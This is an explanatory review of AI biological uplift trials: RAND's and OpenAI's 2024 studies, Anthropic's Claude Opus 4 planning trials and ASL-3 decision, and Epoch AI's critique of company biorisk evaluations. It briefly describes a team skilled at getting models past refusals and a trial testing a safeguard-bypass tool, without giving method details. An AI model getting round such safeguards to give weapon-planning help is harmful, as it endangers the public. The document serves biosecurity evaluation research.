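# Biological uplift studies of AI, and whether they test chat assistants or agents

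## What an uplift study measures, and how an agent differs from a chat assistant

Biological uplift studies are experiments that measure how much better people do at biology tasks relevant to weapons with an AI model and the internet than with the internet alone. The models are large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because these models have learned a great deal of published biology, researchers and governments worry that they could help people with little training overcome obstacles that used to stop them. The research institute RAND and the company OpenAI published the first trials in January 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported its own in 2025. Companies now tie the release of new models to such tests, and the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models.

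Biological uplift studies measure how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet, which is called uplift. Textbooks, papers and videos already explain much of what a model can explain, and a model that correctly recites a textbook adds nothing if the person could have looked up the passage. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that measures how far access to a model shifts human performance on a task, compared with performance without it.

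Researchers use "uplift" in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers count any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute has misuse by bad actors in mind, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the change from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it implies an improvement, while access to a model can leave people no better off, or worse off. In these trials, uplift is a difference between groups of people, which can be zero or negative.

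### The standard design

Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups. The control group can use the internet but no AI model, while the other group can use both. If participants chose their own group, the keener or more technical ones might all pick the AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the people. Both groups do the same task in the same amount of time. Graders then score the work against a rubric, a written list of what earns points, without knowing which group produced it.

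*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed this pattern closely. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory and five tasks with fixed criteria for success. An independent statistician ran the random assignment. Two couriers, who had no part in the assessment, collected the two groups' samples and shuffled them together before anyone measured them. When the task is a written plan, the graders have to be experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, had at least two technical experts and two security experts score each plan, and called in another when scores differed by three or more points on an eleven-point scale.

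Graders can work without knowing which participants had AI, but participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of AI may change how hard they try or how much they trust an answer.

Limiting the control group to the internet no longer keeps it from using AI, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, note that some researchers aim for the internet as it stood in 2023 and that this is difficult to recreate. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites and AI search summaries on the participants' laptops and on the network. Control participants can also cheat by opening a chat assistant at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug outside it. If many participants cheat, the control group does better and the measured uplift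 shrinks. But a very strict control group may do worse than an ordinary person with today's internet would, which makes the model look more useful than it is.

Many studies recruit novices, participants with little or no practical training in biology, but they set different cutoffs, so two studies of novices may describe different people. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a finished biology degree. A biology graduate who had never worked in a lab would qualify for Hong's study but not Gupta's, while a biology undergraduate who had spent a summer practising those techniques would qualify only for Gupta's.

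The choice of participants also limits how far a result applies to other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues for separate estimates by type of user. Lone individuals mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting. An organized group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may gain little relative to its already high capability, though even a small gain could matter more there.

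Three more terms recur in descriptions of these trials:

- An unsafeguarded model is a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and vetted testers use it because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.
- A wet lab is a physical biology laboratory, as opposed to work on paper or on a computer.
- Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing, such as a steady hand with a pipette.

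### Uplift as a number

In an invented trial, the control group scores 20% on average and the group with the model scores 30%. Uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference (30 − 20), or 1.5× as a ratio (30 ÷ 20). A rise from 2% to 3% is also 1.5× but only 1 percentage point, while a rise from 60% to 70% is 10 points but only about 1.17×. If the control group scores 60%, the ratio can't exceed about 1.67×, because nobody can score above 100%. A ratio therefore means little without the control group's score. When each participant either succeeds or fails, researchers often report the ratio of the two groups' success rates, called the "risk ratio".

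Next comes the question of how far to trust the 10 points. Suppose each group had ten people, and individual scores had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their group's average) of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is then

20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 8.9 points.

For groups this small, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors, or 19 points, to either side. So the trial's result is an uplift of 10 points with an interval from −9 to +29. The interval includes zero, so the researchers would have to report "no significant difference". This would not show that the model has no effect, because the trial leaves a wide range of effects possible, including an uplift of 29 points, which would more than double people's scores.

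A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true uplift were 10 points, the invented trial would detect it less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 64 people per group. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with roughly 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The power of such a plan depends on how accurate the assumed success rates are. If a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group finishes, the same number of people provides far less information.

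Low statistical power is a practical problem because readers tend to take a null result as reassurance. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, warns that people may conclude there is no risk when they should conclude that the study's design can't detect it. The essay adds that small studies persist because a well-powered trial costs millions of dollars.

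Researchers disagree about what threshold a result should meet. By convention, a result is significant when chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for novel claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. It also recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals instead of only whether a result is significant. Gupta and colleagues keep the 5% level, with a correction for testing many measures at once, but also require a gain of at least a tenth of the scale. The invented trial would narrowly meet their size requirement but fail their significance test.

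At the stricter 0.5% threshold, the trial with 64 people per group would detect a true 10-point uplift only about half the time. A rule that guards mainly against false alarms may be sensible in psychology, but it looks harder to defend in biosecurity, at least for small studies, because a missed danger there could do far more harm than a false alarm.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran volunteers through a trial protocol and concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They would rather describe in detail how people use the model, and they argue that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go choice that needs a single answer. Detailed description explains why a participant got stuck, which an average does not. But companies' safety frameworks tie protections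 to thresholds, and anyone deciding whether a model has crossed one needs an estimate of how large the uplift is.

### Chat assistants and agents

"Access to a model" can mean two quite different things, depending on who chooses the next step and who carries it out.

A chat assistant answers messages, while the person decides what to ask, judges the replies and acts on them. With an agent, the person sets a goal, and the model plans and takes a series of steps itself, using tools such as search, code or laboratory software. A scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and lets it work over many steps. The same model can serve as a chat assistant or, inside a scaffold, as an agent.

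Someone using a chat assistant to compare two published data sets might ask which method to use, copy the suggested code, run it, get an error, paste the error back and try again. They need to know how to run code and to notice when something has gone wrong. An agent given the same question finds the data, writes the code, runs it, corrects the error and returns a result. The agent does much of the work that the chat user had to do, although its user may also be less likely to catch a mistake.

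The boundary between chat assistants and agents is gradual. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, counts a system as an agent only if it meets four conditions. The system must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by independently using tools at least three times, change things in its environment as well as converse, and handle loosely specified tasks. For autonomy, the index uses an existing scale based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A chat assistant's user is an operator, while someone who occasionally checks on an agent is close to an observer.

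Some products fall between chat assistants and agents. A chat product may take one question, search dozens of web pages by itself, and return a report. The model chooses its own steps during the search, so to that extent it acts as an agent. But it only gathers and summarizes information, and the person still decides what to do with the report and does it. Staufer and colleagues separate chat products with web search from browser agents largely for this reason. In an uplift study, such a product is best described as a chat assistant with an agent-like search tool. Studies should mention when participants had this tool, because it can save them hours of work that the control group must do by hand.

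The distinction between agents and chat assistants matters more in biology as the software improves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate several specialized biological tools across a whole workflow, from reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. A trial in which people typed questions into a chat window provides little evidence about agents used this way.

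Two questions therefore sort the evidence:

1. Does a person work with the model, or does the model work alone?
2. Is the output text, computer work or wet-lab work?

The kind of output matters because success in one kind does not carry over to another. A participant can write an excellent plan and lack the tacit knowledge to carry out its first step. An uplift of 1.5× on an essay is therefore a different finding from an uplift of 1.5× at the bench. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found paper planning "highly dubious" as a stand-in for doing the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that nobody should directly compare uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

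### Tests of agents working alone

A study in which the model works alone, without a human participant, is a capability test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a set of computer-based biology tasks for agents. Such tests are cheap compared with trials involving people, and SecureBio estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Researchers can also rerun them on every new model, which isn't possible with human trials.

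A capability test cannot measure uplift because it has no control group. Suppose an agent completes 60% of a set of tasks. The agent may add only speed if people with just the internet would also complete 60%, but it may add a great deal if they would complete 5%. Some tests include a human baseline, in which experts attempt the same tasks. This shows how the agent compares with experts, but not how much better a novice would do with the agent than without it.

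An agent's score can overstate or understate how much it would help a user. A novice may set the agent the wrong goal or fail to recognize a wrong answer, and so get less out of it than its score suggests. But testers may also have used a poor scaffold, in which case a determined user with more time could get more. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents "could lower expertise barriers". The "could" is appropriate because they tested agents, and the effect on people is an inference.

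A direct test of whether agents give people more uplift than chat assistants would need three groups doing the same task: a control group with internet access, a chat group and an agent group. The chat group's score minus the control group's gives the uplift from chat, and the agent group's score minus the chat group's gives what the agent adds. Both AI groups would have to use the same underlying model with the same safeguards. Otherwise, a gain from a newer model could be mistaken for a gain from the agent's scaffold. All participants should get the same training in using AI, and the researchers should log which steps the person took and which the agent took. Gupta and colleagues did use three groups, but to separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. One group never had the model, one had it from the start, and one wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan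 with it.

The three-way comparison would need many participants, because the difference between an agent and a chat assistant may be smaller than the difference between a chat assistant and no assistant. If people using an agent scored an average of 5 points higher than people using a chat assistant, and scores varied as much as in the invented trial, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

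## The first trials: RAND and OpenAI in January 2024

In a 2023 classroom exercise, three small groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the exercise had no control group, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published the results of a trial that had a control group.

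### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three researchers to play malicious non-state actors planning a biological attack. The study used four scenarios, about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region and a private military company, and specified each group's aims, target and resources. Three teams worked on each scenario. All three had the internet, and two also had a language model, called LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. Mouton and colleagues withheld the models' names so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan.

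Most participants were not novices. The suggested team had a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well, so the main comparison is between fairly capable groups.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans on a nine-point scale. A score of 1 meant the plan was wholly unworkable, 7 or more counted as "satisfactory", and 9 meant it had no discernible flaws. The experts scored the plans separately, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalizes lopsided plans because an attack needs both parts to work. For example, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while an ordinary average would give it 3.

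The average scores of the twelve teams were:

| Access | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. If the models had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The separate comparisons for each model were not significant either, so the trial found no measurable change in viability. No team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory.

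The trial had only twelve teams, and the 95% interval for the models' effect, calculated from their scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A true gain of one point would have been statistically significant only about half the time, and Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Still, even a gain of 0.8 points, the top of the interval, would have raised the average plan's score only to 4.3, well short of satisfactory. The trial therefore gives some evidence that these models did not turn poor plans into workable ones, at least for teams like these.

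Differences in skill between teams were much larger than any difference the models made. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with model access. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting models to answer questions they would normally refuse, but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. That score is less certain than the others because only four experts rated the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs showed that the team owed its result mainly to careful reading of published research and hardly at all to the model.

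None of these three teams had a matching team that used only the internet. The two inexperienced teams did badly with a model, but they might have done worse without one. RAND's trial therefore provides no estimate of uplift for novices, although much of the public concern is about them.

Refusals make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. One team said that the model "just saves time". LLM B answered more freely, but in small pieces that the teams had to check. One team that reported getting the information it needed from LLM B wrote the lowest-scoring of the twelve main plans.

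Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The trial can't establish this for LLM A, because LLM A refused requests and the trial did not include a model without safeguards. The evidence from LLM B is somewhat better, since LLM B answered more freely and its teams still did no better than the control teams.

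Elsewhere they are more careful, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and offering other explanations for the low scores. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the design may have kept them from developing a realistic plan. Biological attacks may also be hard to plan. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, only 36 involved a biological weapon.

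### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested more people on shorter and more specific tasks. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model. Everyone worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours.

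Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing a larger quantity), formulation and release. Each task covered a different biological agent and process so that no participant would learn a complete route to a weapon. Participants answered in writing, taking about 20 to 30 minutes per task.

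Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

With GPT-4, experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. Students gained 0.25 points in accuracy and 0.41 in completeness. Innovation scores were low in every group, and the model neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier. OpenAI cautioned that completeness might have risen partly because language models produce long answers, while people searching the internet do not write down every detail they find.

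The experts showed larger gains than the students, but the difference may come from the people, the model or chance. The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time dealing with refusals. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI fixed this problem when it repeated the exercise with the later model by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version.

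OpenAI summarized the first trial as showing "at most a mild uplift". The gains were small on a ten-point scale, none was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. It treated an accuracy score of at least 8 as a level of increased concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either.

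The words "at most" are too strong, because a trial with 25 people per group leaves room for a considerably larger effect.

### The dispute over the correction

Testing many outcomes makes false positives likely. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures across five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50 comparisons. If the model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level would be 92%.

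OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons the threshold falls to 0.1%. This prevents most false alarms but also misses many real effects. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at 0.1% is likely to detect only effects larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 at the usual 5%.

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the test OpenAI should have run. In his view, the correction is meant for studies that search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, and this study had the obvious hypothesis that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had made an honest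 mistake that led it to underreport the risk.

Marcus is probably right that a single test of accuracy would have answered the main question better than dozens of separate tests. But OpenAI's report lists five measures without naming one as primary, and choosing accuracy after seeing the results brings back some of the risk the correction is meant to prevent. Hong and colleagues later avoided this kind of dispute by registering their primary outcome before the trial.

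Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point level with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to winning five coin flips in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the tasks are not independent, because the same people did all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable biologists, it could lead on every task for that reason alone. Marcus also observed that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach that level on the formulation task. The counts were 4 out of 25 and 1 out of 25, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 17% of the time.

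OpenAI had warned against relying on statistical significance, because false negatives are worse than false positives in a warning system for dangerous models. The experts' measured gain is 0.88 points whichever test is used. Nobody had established whether a gain of that size on written answers would make a real attack more likely, which is a harder problem than the choice of test.

### Why critics called the trials inconclusive

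Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued against treating either study as conclusive. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but its teams had only written plans. OpenAI referred to "biological threat creation" when its participants had only gathered information.

Walsh also objects to the scoring. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing. The rule makes sense if the aim is to predict whether a procedure would work, but it can hide what people learned from the model. RAND's single viability score has a similar weakness, because two plans can receive the same score for different reasons, and knowing the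 reasons would help in choosing safeguards.

Walsh's complaint that OpenAI used only one threat scenario seems mistaken, since each of the five tasks concerned a different biological agent and process. His concern about who runs these studies is stronger. A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, but an outside organization may be unable to get a version without safeguards. In these trials, OpenAI could give its experts a research-only model, while RAND's teams had to deal with refusals.

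Peppin and colleagues found many of the same weaknesses and added that information is only one part of what an attacker needs. Laboratory skills, equipment and materials remain serious obstacles, and they knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages. They also noted that Gryphon Scientific was involved in both trials. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 team members, two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with it, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Both trials failed to find a significant effect, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups.

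Both research teams had already conceded much of this criticism. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their null result might be due to the small sample, and that they had studied only planning. OpenAI stated that its trial could detect only very large effects, that information alone is not enough to create a threat, and that its students were more experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. It also had reason to keep the trial small, both because of cost and because each additional participant is another person who learns about biological threats. The criticism applies most strongly to the headlines and summaries, which readers were more likely to remember than the limitations.

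Walsh took these weaknesses to mean that the question was still open, whereas Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about current models, although they added that dismissing the potential for harm would be "irresponsible". Much of this disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted strong evidence before accepting that AI increases the risk, while OpenAI worried more about missing a real danger. The trials make it unlikely that the chatbots of 2023 had a dramatic effect for the kinds of people tested, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

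### Chat assistants, written answers and the models of 2023

In both trials, people questioned a chat assistant and wrote text. RAND's teams could use their model only through a custom chat window. For security reasons, OpenAI gave GPT-4 neither web browsing nor Advanced Data Analysis, a feature that let it write and run code, so participants had to do all the searching themselves. OpenAI listed the lack of tools as a limitation and acknowledged that tools could make the model noticeably more useful for these tasks.

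The introduction to OpenAI's report does raise the possibility that a model with access to a cloud lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely, could carry out steps of the process by itself. Neither January trial tested anything like this, so they provide no estimate of the uplift from agents. They also provide no estimate of what anyone could do in a wet lab. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues still knew of no public experiments on the danger that AI agents could misdirect automated laboratories.

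RAND used models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, so the results also don't show what current models can do.

Later work from RAND reached a very different conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that they gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure. They also argued that safety assessments placed too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier. But their work had no control group, and nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. In 2025, Anthropic compared people with and without AI, using newer models, and found a much larger effect than the first trials had.

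## Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4 and Epoch AI's critique, 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. This result was below the level at which Anthropic, by its own analysis, expected significant added risk, but the company still released Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models.

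### The planning trial

Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups also had an unsafeguarded version of one of the new models. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

| Access | Average score | Uplift |
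|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Every participant made critical errors, including those who used Opus 4. Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of these errors than the control group's plans.

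Opus 4's lead of 38 percentage points is probably not due to chance, although Anthropic's description of the trial does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations or 95% intervals, the lead is clearly significant. If they are standard errors, it just misses significance at the 5% level, but this reading is implausible. With nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of about 39 points in individual scores, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 that average 25.

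The trial's design has weaknesses that reanalysing the results cannot fix. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not say whether participants were randomly assigned or whether the graders knew which group each plan came from. Deloitte also questioned the models for Anthropic in a separate expert test, wrote a set of knowledge questions and helped develop an agent test. Anthropic considered all these results when it chose the protections, but because Deloitte worked on all of the tests, the results are less independent of each other than they look.

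Anthropic presents the trial as an update to RAND's null result, arguing that models had improved greatly since 2023. Models had improved, but Anthropic also used different participants, a different rubric and models without safeguards, so better models may not explain the whole difference in results.

### The thresholds and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary safety framework that bases protections on what a model can do. It requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

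For the planning trial, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8× acceptable and an uplift of 5× or more a significant additional risk. If the uplift fell between these thresholds, the trial alone could not show whether the risk was acceptable. The thresholds came from Anthropic's own unpublished threat analysis. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from earlier in 2025, explains that they were meant for a "real-world" trial, in which tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence would also matter. Anthropic also applied them to written plans, which it considered cautious because a written plan is a much weaker test.

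The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to an average score of 70%. Opus 4's users averaged 63%, which was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The size of the trial supports that judgment. With nine people per group, and if the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8× to 4×, so the true value could easily be above 2.8×. Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 1.2× to 2.7×, which fits Anthropic's decision to release that model under the lower ASL-2 protections. But if the ± figures are 95% intervals, Sonnet 4's range also extends past 2.8×. Sonnet 4's narrow margin below 2.8× is also less reassuring because Anthropic tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released.

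The ratio also depends on the rubric. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, but the figure fell to 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric. If the old rubric had raised every ratio in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have reached about 3.5×. There is no way to know whether the old rubric would have done this, but the scoring changed while the thresholds stayed the same, so a result just below a threshold is weak evidence that the model falls short of it.

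The trial was only part of the case for ASL-3. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although it still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Opus 4 also scored higher than earlier models on agent tests.

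Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not established that the model needed them and might return it to the lower level after more testing. It also wanted practice in running the protections before they became necessary. The protections included separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information, and stronger security against theft of Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that when the company could not rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution".

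This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, because adding safeguards to a harmless model does less harm than releasing a dangerous one without them. But the ASL-3 designation does not mean Anthropic found that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon.

### Two smaller trials

Anthropic ran another trial to test whether a known method of bypassing its safeguards would give people useful help. According to the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic divided 24 novices with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight. One group had internet search, one had an unsafeguarded model, and one had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the bypass method. All participants had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus.

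Only the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than the control group. People using the safeguarded model did no better than people with the internet, even though technical problems gave them an extra day. Anthropic concluded that this safeguarding method badly degraded the model's answers, but cautioned that other methods might not. With eight people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so the safeguarded model might still have helped moderately. The unsafeguarded model's advantage is a second sign, after the main trial, that 2025 models improved novices' written plans.

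Anthropic's only laboratory evidence at that point was much weaker. In 2024, the company ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols in a wet lab, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. All the participants, with or without Claude, did surprisingly well.

A pilot in which everyone succeeds can't show uplift, because AI can't improve on the control group's results. Anthropic inferred from the pilot that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. That is reasonable for simple protocols, but harder procedures may depend far more on practice. The company acknowledged that the experiment was very small and the tasks fairly basic, and it co-sponsored a larger laboratory study. Hong and colleagues later published a randomized trial large enough to give a more useful answer.

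### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of the biological risk tests that eight AI companies had or had not reported. Ho and Berg used the Opus 4 decision as their main example. They found that models had quickly saturated the public benchmarks, that companies disclosed too little about their other tests, and that none of the tests properly covered the physical obstacles to making a weapon.

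#### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can grade. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg considered two of the three most common benchmarks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and LAB-Bench, largely saturated. The Proxy's questions often resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench is a broader test of biology research skills. In one part, models must find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

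Ho and Berg put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and are designed to draw on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic called the test saturated because its models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model at the time scored only 43.8%, which left plenty of room to improve.

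The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Anthropic wanted to rule out dangerous ability by showing that a model was worse than experts, and the VCT could no longer be used for that. But it could still measure progress between models, which is what saturation normally refers to. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much the format matters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an easier version with a single correct choice per question, which hid an improvement that showed up on the recommended version. There, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

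A year later, the VCT was still not saturated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares companies' risk thresholds, lists a VCT score of about 52% for a model released in 2026. It describes knowledge tests as saturated, but scores on tests of tacit knowledge and biological design as still rising.

Saturation makes benchmarks less useful just when the risk becomes more plausible. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because nobody knows how well answering questions predicts success at the real task.

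#### Undisclosed methods and the 125% puzzle

Ho and Berg found most of the remaining tests too vaguely described to interpret, and they used the planning trial to show why. Anthropic's upper threshold was an uplift of 5×. With the control group at 25%, a group with the model would have to average

5 × 25% = 125%.

If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift over the control group is 4×, so even if every participant with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the trial would not have reached the level of significant additional risk.

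Anthropic also gave the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two scores, the group with the model would need to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it might be the difference divided by the higher score. By that formula, an uplift of 5× gives 0.8 whatever the control group's score, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The two thresholds would then be equivalent, and the puzzle would remain.

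Ho and Berg point out that scores might be able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic does not state the range. More likely, the thresholds came from thinking about "real-world" trials, where few people in the control group would succeed and a rise from 2% to 10% would be an uplift of 5×. That threshold makes little sense when the control group already scores 25%, since five times that would be 125%. Anthropic had also preregistered a more usable criterion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average score of 80% in the group with the model. Against a control group at 25%, that would be an uplift of 3.2×.

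The mistake did not make Anthropic less cautious in this case, because the decision depended on the lower threshold of 2.8×. But a trial cannot confirm the risk if its upper threshold is out of reach.

Some secrecy is justified because a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but disclosing the range of possible scores would not. Ho and Berg also worried that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and they would trust outside evaluators more. Reed and colleagues checked the Claude 4 report against STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, and found that no test at least partially met more than 11 of the 23 criteria. They excluded uplift trials, so their result supports the general complaint about disclosure but does not bear on the planning trial.

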